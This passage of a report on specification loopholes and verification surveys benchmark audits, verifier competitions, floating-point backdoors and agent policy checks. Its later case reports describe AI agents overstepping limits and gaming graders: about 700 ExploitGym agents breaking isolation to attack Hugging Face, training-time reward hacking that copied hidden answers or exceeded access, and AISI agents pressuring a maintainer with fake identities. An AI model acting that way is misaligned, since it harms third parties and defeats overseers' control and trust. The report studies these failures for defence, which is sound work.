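In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered stacking matrices, but the altered test checked multiplying them. The right answer to such a task is "inconclusive", since the description doesn't determine the result. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer in 57% of these runs but certified a conflict in 32%. Those certificates must depend on something other than the description, such as the existing code or the model's general knowledge.

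To test SpecGuard on mistakes that nobody planted, Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 real conflicts between tests and intended behaviour from GitHub projects. SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine cases and proved eight of them. It missed one and was inconclusive on the other 12. The researchers found these cases by searching for phrases such as "wrong assertion", so developers had already noticed them all. Conflicts that nobody has reported may be harder to detect.

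### Errors in human-written specifications

Researchers often judge a machine-written specification by comparing it with a human-written one. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined how reliable the human-written ones are by auditing CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification in Lean. A model gets credit for its own specification only if it proves that it is equivalent to the reference.

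The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 found them while trying to write specifications and prove them equivalent to the references, and Sosso and colleagues inspected the results. The CLEVER team then reviewed and accepted every finding. The audit marked 81 problems as faulty in total, because one more had a faulty supporting definition. Agents based on two other models reported benchmark faults in 76 and 62 of those 81.

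In 48 of the 80 references, the mistake was in how the author had used Lean. The most common such mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, suppose the intended requirement is that if a list isn't empty, the answer is its largest element. The faulty version would require that the list isn't empty and the answer is its largest element. No answer can satisfy this for an empty list, so no program can satisfy the specification. In other references, the author had misread the English description.

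Claude's specifications rarely had mistakes of this kind. Their errors were mostly missing constraints, the kind that creates loopholes. By Claude's own account, ten of its specifications were faulty in the first run and two after it received written guidelines, examples and test cases.

Another 13 problems had a sound reference that no generated specification matched, because the English description supported more than one reading. For example, a description might ask for the largest element of a list without specifying the result for an empty list, so one specification could require a particular answer there while another allowed any. Claude wrote 290 alternative specifications for 105 problems to try to find the reference's reading, but only 15 matched.

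An equivalence proof can also succeed for a bad reason. CLEVER requires a proof that, for every program f,

f satisfies specification 1 on all inputs ⇔ f satisfies specification 2 on all inputs

If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides of the equivalence are false for every f, so the equivalence is true regardless of what the specifications require. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring the specifications to agree on each input separately, or requiring a program that satisfies each of them.

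These problems affect how far other results can be trusted. Biyani and Dvijotham report that SpecGuard's first agent wrote specifications equivalent to the human-written ones for 180 of 187 simple problems in another benchmark, VERINA. This is good evidence that the agent can formalise simple tasks, but weaker evidence that its specifications were right, because the human-written ones may contain mistakes.

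### Why search and proof work better together

The CLEVER audit allows a rough comparison of ways to find a faulty specification. Sosso and colleagues report that other researchers had run randomly generated cases against the 161 specifications and flagged 18. When the three AI systems wrote programs for the reference specifications and tried to prove the programs correct, they reported that the reference was faulty in 39 to 44 of the 81 faulty problems. On most of the others, they proved a program correct against the faulty specification, more often when the fault weakened the specification. Writing a second specification and trying to prove it equivalent to the reference exposed most of the remaining faults.

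The failed equivalence proofs were useful because the agents had to explain them, often with an input on which the two specifications disagreed. A failed proof alone is less informative. An earlier tool for Dafny tries only to prove that a specification is strong, and classifies it as weak if the proof fails. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its classifications scored 0.66 against the final certified labels. DafnyCert, which follows a failed proof with a search for a rival program, scored 0.90. The search made DafnyCert much slower, using 58 hours of computing time compared with about two for the earlier tool.

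Search and proof also fail for different reasons. DafnyCert left 268 weak specifications uncertified, usually because its search found no valid inputs, or found some but none that separated the two programs. It left 72 strong ones uncertified because their proofs needed steps that Dafny couldn't find by itself, such as induction on the length of a list. Those proof attempts failed within seconds, so more computing time probably wouldn't have helped.

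Silva and colleagues completed four of the missing certificates by hand and gave the other 336 to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5. A separate program checked that each certificate left the method and specification unchanged, contained no unproved assumptions, and passed Dafny's own checks. It accepted all 336, 279 of them at the first attempt. The certificates cost about $0.27 each. The agent didn't have to be trustworthy, because bad guesses could waste money but couldn't get a false certificate accepted unless the checking program or Dafny had a fault.

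Someone still has to decide whether a rival program is bad or the reference doesn't match its task description. Concrete cases seem to make this decision easier. In DafnyCert, two authors separately compared ten disputed specifications with their task descriptions and agreed on all ten.

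## Competitions and field studies: how verified systems have held up

Most of the proofs described so far concern small programs or networks that researchers chose themselves. A yearly competition shows more broadly what neural-network verifiers can do, and in a few field studies, researchers have looked for faults in finished software that its developers had already proved correct.

### The 2026 verification competition

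The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13. The organisers run every tool themselves, on cloud computers of equal cost. Each task, or "instance", consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances from 24 benchmarks.

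Many of the properties concern robustness. An image classifier has to give the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. As with individual fairness, a classifier that gives every image the same label would pass, so the people who train these networks also report accuracy.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It proved 1,982 properties (58.8%) and refuted 1,182 (35.0%). It left 208 undecided (6.2%) and drew a penalty on the last one. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks:

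| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
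| VGG-16 images | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex needed days of computing to check one property on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, each within a limit of 116 seconds.

Verifiers have also solved problems designed to be hard. One benchmark converts random 3-SAT logic puzzles into neural networks, using a construction inspired by the Reluplex paper's proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each. These puzzles were not worst cases, which verifiers still can't handle.

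The overall percentages are weak evidence of how often a verifier would succeed on a network somebody wanted to deploy. Almost a third of the instances come from the sentence classifiers, which are tiny. The vision-transformer benchmark excludes properties that a basic method could prove or a standard attack could refute, which leaves only the harder ones. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, though every tool's team could vote on which ones to include.

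A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but failed to settle 77 of the 200 properties of vision transformers with about 2,000 times fewer parameters. Part of the reason is that some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change. Transformers, including language models, also contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ordinary ReLU networks, which makes their outputs harder to bound.

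Training a network to be verifiable makes proofs easier but lowers its accuracy. In one benchmark of image classifiers trained this way, one network labelled 57.2% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 35.5% would keep their correct label if every pixel value changed by up to 8/255 of the full range. Across six such networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties (5%), even with 1,000 seconds for each.

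### What the scoring rewards

A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

The heavy penalty is supposed to discourage guessing. Suppose a tool can't settle an instance but suspects that the property holds. If q is the chance that the organisers will mark this answer wrong, the expected score from guessing is

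10(1 − q) − 150q

which is positive whenever q is below 1/16. A tool that is right more than about 94% of the time therefore gains by guessing.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, they accept the reported violation if its counterexample is valid, and otherwise accept the claim that the property holds. Tools don't have to supply proofs for the organisers to check, so an unsupported claim that a property holds earns full points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

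SobolBox is a testing tool that samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer openly describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition counted 204 of them as proved properties, including 115 for ACAS Xu. SobolBox drew only two penalties in the whole track, so its verdicts were mostly right, or at least nobody refuted them, but they are test results and not proofs. On many ACAS Xu instances, it also took over a minute, while α,β-CROWN finished a proof in about two seconds.

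The vision transformer benchmark shows how much the scoring depends on rival tools. A tool called ACT took first place by reporting that all 200 properties hold, ahead of α,β-CROWN with 123. A program that always answered "holds" would have got the same score. ACT's result is surprising because it proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127, and drew ten penalties on other benchmarks. The result may still be right, but the designers had already removed most properties with findable counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

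The scoring rule has a specification loophole because it is meant to reward proofs but accepts any claim that nobody refutes. The organisers know this and have two remedies. One is to include benchmarks with known answers, such as the logic puzzles and a set called SoundnessBench, in which some properties have counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. The other, a longer-term goal, is to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

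In 2026, two tools received penalties for false claims on SoundnessBench's 60 instances, eight for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. Most of the other tools failed to find the hidden counterexamples. PyRAT, which came third overall, found seven, compared with 45 for α,β-CROWN, but made no false claims.

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main track. Penalties were also given for missing counterexamples, so the counts overstate how often verifiers reached a wrong verdict. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 of the 1,135 penalties, and its developer blames a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the sentence classifiers, so it lost its whole score on that benchmark, although it had solved 89% of the instances. If it had answered "unknown" those 86 times, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

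The runner-up, Vibecheck, drew no penalties and solved 3,108 instances, only 56 fewer than the winner. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Its source code is public, but it returns verdicts without checkable proofs. The evidence for those verdicts therefore comes from a form of adversarial testing, in which none of 12 other tools contradicted them.

### Why the organisers tightened the check on counterexamples

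Confirming a counterexample takes only one run of the network, but rounding can make the result unclear. Computers round almost every number, so a genuine counterexample can appear to miss a property's exact limits slightly. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount.

But this tolerance can let a tool refute a true property. In the small network from the theory section, y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), y never exceeds 1 for any x from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, however, a tool could submit x = 1.00005 as a counterexample, because y is then 1.0001. Another tool could prove the same property, and both would be right under the rules.

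In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input of every counterexample to meet the original limits exactly. They then ran the network on that input themselves, with a fixed version of a standard program, and sorted the results into three groups:

- If the output clearly violated the property, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had claimed a proof was wrong.
- If the output violated the property only after allowing an error of 0.0001, the tool still got its 10 points, but the organisers didn't penalise tools that had claimed a proof.
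- Otherwise the counterexample was invalid, and the tool lost 150 points.

The organisers call this a compromise. The program used to judge results also rounds its numbers, so a different version of it or a different processor could change the verdict on a borderline case.

### From competition networks to language models

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, slightly more than the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It is far smaller than a model with a few billion parameters, which Hatfield-Dodds calls small. Many of the competition's proofs also cover only inputs close to a single input.

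The sentence classifiers are the systems in the competition most like chatbots. One recognises when somebody is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. For each test sentence, the benchmark's designers generated paraphrases, used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all of them. The classifier had to give every point in the box the correct label, and this held for only 39% of the boxes.

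Some points in a box don't correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be something no user could type. The proof covers only the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 units, and not the far larger language model that produced the numbers. If that model places an unusual paraphrase outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to that paraphrase.

One obstacle to proving something about a whole language model is the number of possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model, and must cover every text up to a certain length, may have to try them all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. A verifier therefore needs either a set of inputs with a structure it can exploit, such as all texts that match a pattern, or access to the model's internals.

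The other obstacle, model size, limits attempts to look inside a model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write that verifiers don't yet scale to a full language model, so they check single layers instead. They study the simplified stand-in networks that researchers use to identify which concepts are active inside a model. They compute an upper bound on how far a stand-in's output can differ from the real layer's when someone replaces words with synonyms. For GPT-2, the bound grew in later layers, to a degree that they think rules out meaningful interpretation. The largest differences that their attacks found also grew, so the growth wasn't due only to loose bounds.

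Retraining one of the stand-ins to make it easier to verify cut the limit by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active concepts would stay in the top 20 after synonym changes. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases, so even a stronger verifier could not prove that GPT-2 is robust to synonyms.

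*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to a whole-model result. It covers all 12 blocks of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and tries to certify that the model's most likely next token stays the same when its input changes slightly. For one size of input change, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

However, the method's computed error margins can be too small, so it multiplies them by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but tests showed that some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, tests found no wrong certificates in 450 cases, including 300 from a smaller model. These cases are 150 samples tested at three sizes each. If the samples are independent, the rule of three limits the error rate to 2%, compared with about 0.7% for 450 independent cases. These certificates depend on a test result, so they aren't proofs in the sense used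 here.

Nobody appears to have published a proof of any safety property for an entire language model in commercial use. For now, Hatfield-Dodds's claim that such models are too large to verify still stands.

### When the order of addition matters

Rounding can also invalidate a proof that treats a network's numbers as exact. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number to a fixed number of significant digits. Verifiers often allow for rounding in their own calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network may round differently.

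Their main example uses double precision, a format with 53 significant binary digits. Between 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) and 2^54, this format can store only even whole numbers. The result of 2^53 + 1 falls exactly between two of them, and the usual rounding rule returns 2^53. The order of the operations therefore changes the answer:

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 2^53 − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

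In exact arithmetic, both lines equal 1. A neural network consists largely of long sums, and the order in which a computer adds the terms depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs it handles at once. On some systems, the order also varies between runs.

In an ordinary network, these differences are usually tiny and matter only when two labels have almost the same score. But an attacker can enlarge them. Szász and colleagues added small detectors to a network that reads handwritten digits. One detector adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number ω, and then subtracts ω. Adding in that order gives 512. If the computer starts with ω instead, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The attacker connects the detector to a backdoor, so the network reads digits normally in the first case and gives wrong answers in the second.

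A change in batch size is enough to trigger the simplest of these backdoors. Running in the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, the network classified 98.11% of digits correctly when it received them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time. Its weights were the same in both cases, so an auditor who confirmed that the provider had deployed the verified weights would notice nothing wrong.

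Szász and colleagues then gave five such networks to eight well-known verifiers. Two of the networks react to the precision of the arithmetic, and each verifier faced the one whose backdoor opens at a precision other than its own. The other three react to the order of addition:

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
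| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

Every verifier missed at least two of the four backdoors it faced. β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the 2026 competition winner α,β-CROWN, did so in all three configurations tested. According to Szász and colleagues, the four verifiers that found the harder order backdoor did so by luck, as their bounds may have been loose enough to include the bad result. The hardest backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments the researchers tested, so testing would have missed it too.

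The networks in the study were deliberately sabotaged, and the study does not estimate how often rounding invalidates a proof about a network built honestly. The rounding problem matters most when the developer has a reason to cheat, as when a lender must prove to a regulator that its model is fair.

Szász and colleagues recommend verifying the deployed network instead of the ideal one. That requires strong assumptions about where it will run. If the system always adds in the same order and rounds in the same way, a verifier that follows the same steps gives a valid guarantee. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst order. They suspect that finding that order is NP-hard and show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always produce it. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which lets programmers limit the rounding error in advance. The study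 doesn't include a verifier that does any of this.

### Bugs in verified software

Ordinary programs are easier to verify than neural networks, and some verified ones have been in use long enough for outsiders to look for bugs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof, but the researchers found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

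Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. The shim-layer bugs belong to the model gap, because the proofs relied on false assumptions about how this code worked.

The specification bug in IronFleet is the kind of loophole this report covers. When a client gets no reply, it resends its request, and the system should carry out the request only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. The researchers removed this guarantee from the code, and the changed version still passed verification. If the request were a bank transfer, the customer could pay twice. DafnyCert and IronSpec later automated much the same check.

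The researchers also built a toolkit to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They knew from the proofs where the remaining bugs were likely to be, so they needed to test only a small part of each system.

A study of compilers gives the best evidence that proof removes bugs from the code it covers. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can silently change what the program does. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, so any disagreement revealed a bug. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

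One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. Csmith at first found errors in CompCert, but in parts that the proof didn't cover. The verified middle part had none of the bugs found in that part of every other compiler. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong translations.

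Compilers are unusually good candidates for proof because their specification is relatively clear. The translated program must behave as the original does. The specifications for the distributed systems had to cover everything clients could expect, and their writers left something out. In both studies, the proofs held for what they covered, and adversarial testing found problems in what they didn't.

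### Checks around AI agents

Since nobody can verify a large language model as a whole, some developers verify the software around it. An AI agent acts through tool calls, such as a request to send an email or issue a refund. A separate program can check each call against a written policy before the call runs, and that program is small enough to verify formally.

Amazon announced in December 2025 that its AgentCore service for AI agents would use policies written in Cedar, Amazon's policy language, to allow or block tool calls. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar* how they checked the language itself. They wrote a simple model of Cedar and proved properties of it, for example that Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits. Customers use a separate, much faster version, so the team also ran both versions on millions of random inputs and compared the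 answers.

Cedar's developers found four bugs while writing the proofs, all in the component that checks policies for mistakes, and 21 more through random testing. They needed the testing because the proofs cover a model of Cedar, not the faster production version. These counts cover bugs found in Cedar during its development and don't measure how often customers write bad policies.

The guarantee covers only whether Cedar applies a policy correctly. Suppose a company wants a manager to approve all large refunds, and writes a policy that lets its agent issue refunds of up to $500. The agent could still refund $2,000 by issuing four refunds of $500. Cedar would correctly permit each one unless the company also gave it a running total and a rule limiting that total. AgentCore can also translate policies from plain English into Cedar, which saves work but adds another step where a requirement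 can get lost.

Checking tool calls has an advantage over checking the model. The policy applies to whatever the agent does, so the guarantee still holds when the developer replaces the model or an attacker tricks it with a hidden instruction. The guarantee fails if the agent can reach the tool by a route that bypasses the check. Testers therefore need to look for such routes and for harmful sequences of calls that the policy allows, because the proof doesn't rule out either.

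## Case reports: deployed systems and the gaps in their specifications

The refund policy in the last example is invented, but people have found similar gaps in a hiring law, two coding benchmarks and two cybersecurity evaluations. Nobody has rerun these cases with a different method, so we can only infer what could have caught a fault earlier.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote, such as software that scores CVs. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

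The auditor computes impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. Checking the combinations would expose the lender from the opening section.

If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

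The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though ordinary discrimination law continues to apply. The missing minimum is a loophole only if the council wanted to stop employers from using biased tools, not just to make the bias public.

The biggest gap is in which tools the law covers. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight is therefore exempt, even if recruiters rate nearly everyone the same and the score determines who gets the job. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to tell anyone if they decide it doesn't.

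For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3.3%) a notice to candidates. An employer that posted neither may be violating the law by using a covered tool without an audit, exploiting a loophole by arranging its hiring so that a decisive tool isn't covered, or not using such tools at all. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" instead of non-compliance.

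Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but the same pattern would appear if employers with bad results decided that the law didn't cover them.

Later research supports this. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law hasn't established an effective auditing regime, partly because it doesn't clearly define which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found only 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months.

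In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, whereas state auditors found 17 potential breaches.

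The Comptroller's office explains in a newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the agency struggled most when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

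Adversarial testing of the draft rules would probably have found the gap in coverage. The city could have asked employment lawyers, or a language model as in the SocioHack experiments, to design a hiring process that relies on a tool but escapes the audit. A solver could also have found the equal-weights case, but somebody would first have had to write the coverage rule as a formula and think to ask for an exempt process in which the tool changes most of the outcomes.

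Neither method would have identified employers that ignored the law. Finding them requires inspectors with access to hiring records, who would also have to guard against the selected samples and false answers described in the audit manipulation experiments.

### Tests that rejected correct programs

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real software issue and the code from before the issue was fixed. The benchmark is meant to measure whether the model can fix the issue, but the grader checks only whether its code passes a set of hidden tests. To assemble the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three software experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

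OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 problems, from the benchmark's 500, that an earlier model, o3, hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They judged that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description.

In 35.5% of the 138 cases, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

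These faults are the opposite of loopholes, because the tests fail programs that do what the description asks. OpenAI's audit sample helps explain this, because it left out every problem that o3 consistently solved. A test that accepts bad programs makes a problem easier, so models are likely to solve it consistently.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers reviewed the flagged tasks with the help of AI agents, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, which is between the results of the two reviews.

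The two headline figures, 59.4% and 30%, have different denominators. The table puts them on the same footing:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, agent-assisted review | SWE-bench Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Judged broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

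The last row counts every task outside the close review as sound, so the true shares could be higher. The SWE-bench Pro figures also don't cover the benchmark's private tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is narrower than "broken" because it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

Only one of OpenAI's four fault categories for SWE-bench Pro describes a loophole, in which tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers, the largest disagreement between them.

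### Passing from memory

Both benchmarks also had loopholes that didn't depend on weak tests. A model can pass by reproducing a published fix it has memorized, which doesn't show that it can write one. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

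Over-strict tests make this loophole worse. A capable programmer who has never seen the fix fails, while a model that has memorised it passes.

OpenAI used adversarial testing to find out how common memorisation was. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to get details from three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems.

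On SWE-bench Pro, some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so by remembering the fix, guessing an unstated requirement or submitting an incomplete fix to a weak test. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark, and had already stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

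Two checks would probably have caught these faults before release. The developers could have looked for over-strict tests by asking several programmers to work from the description alone, then checking whether the tests rejected any correct solutions. SpecGuard automates a related comparison between descriptions and tests. The developers could also have looked for loopholes by telling an agent to pass the tests without solving the task. An agent with access to the commit history would probably have found the answers there quickly.

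### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each one, an AI agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Agents were instructed to use only that vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's grader never checked the method, so an agent could pass with a correct flag from any source.

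In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages during an ExploitGym evaluation at OpenAI. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked.

The attack violated the agents' instructions and the isolation they were supposed to work in. The grader had a loophole, since it accepted flags that agents had obtained in forbidden ways. The evaluation was also badly set up, because many of its tasks had no legitimate solution.

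The agents didn't know about the loophole. They had worked out how to produce correct flags but believed the grader would check their method, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that didn't exist. Fixing the grader would therefore probably not have prevented the attack.

The impossible tasks seem to have mattered more. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

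ExploitGym roughly estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs, or at least 269 tasks, are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If that is right, models have passed about 70 or more tasks without using the intended vulnerability, a mismatch that would be worth checking.

OpenAI also found loopholes in the training of the model that led the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own outputs with those of a hidden version, but it gained access to the hidden version and copied it. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a specific update time. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent went beyond its permitted access to change it. Both agents received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and probing became more common over the training runs that contributed to the model.

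OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier signs. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July led to another investigation, OpenAI paused some evaluations and fixed the vulnerability it had found. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

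Since the incident, OpenAI has restricted network access from its research systems, added separate layers of isolation and extended automated monitoring of the models' reasoning. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its detection methods after learning what to look for.

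Clearer instructions might also help. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models using its production software and instructions attacked out-of-scope systems less than 1% as often as models using the simpler software and instructions from its research.

Two simple checks might have exposed the faults in the evaluation. Testers could have submitted a flag obtained in a forbidden way to see whether the grader accepted it. They could also have watched how agents behaved on a few impossible tasks, as in the ImpossibleBench experiments, in an environment with no connection to shared systems.

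Formal verification might have helped remove some impossible tasks. One agent concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the output of the vulnerable code. A verifier can sometimes prove that secret data never reaches an output, at least in small programs.

A proof that the network rules blocked every forbidden connection would have been less useful, because the agents exploited unknown faults in supporting software, which fall in the model gap.

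### An evaluation with open internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar incident in August 2026. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

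This case is closer to a loophole than the attack on Hugging Face was. The instructions didn't prohibit social engineering or using the internet in this way, because AISI had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told. The agents did break other people's rules, including the terms of service of GitHub, which hosted the project.

The set-up was also faulty in some runs, where a badly configured prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. This can't fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in runs where agents had everything they needed.

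The model made a large difference:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
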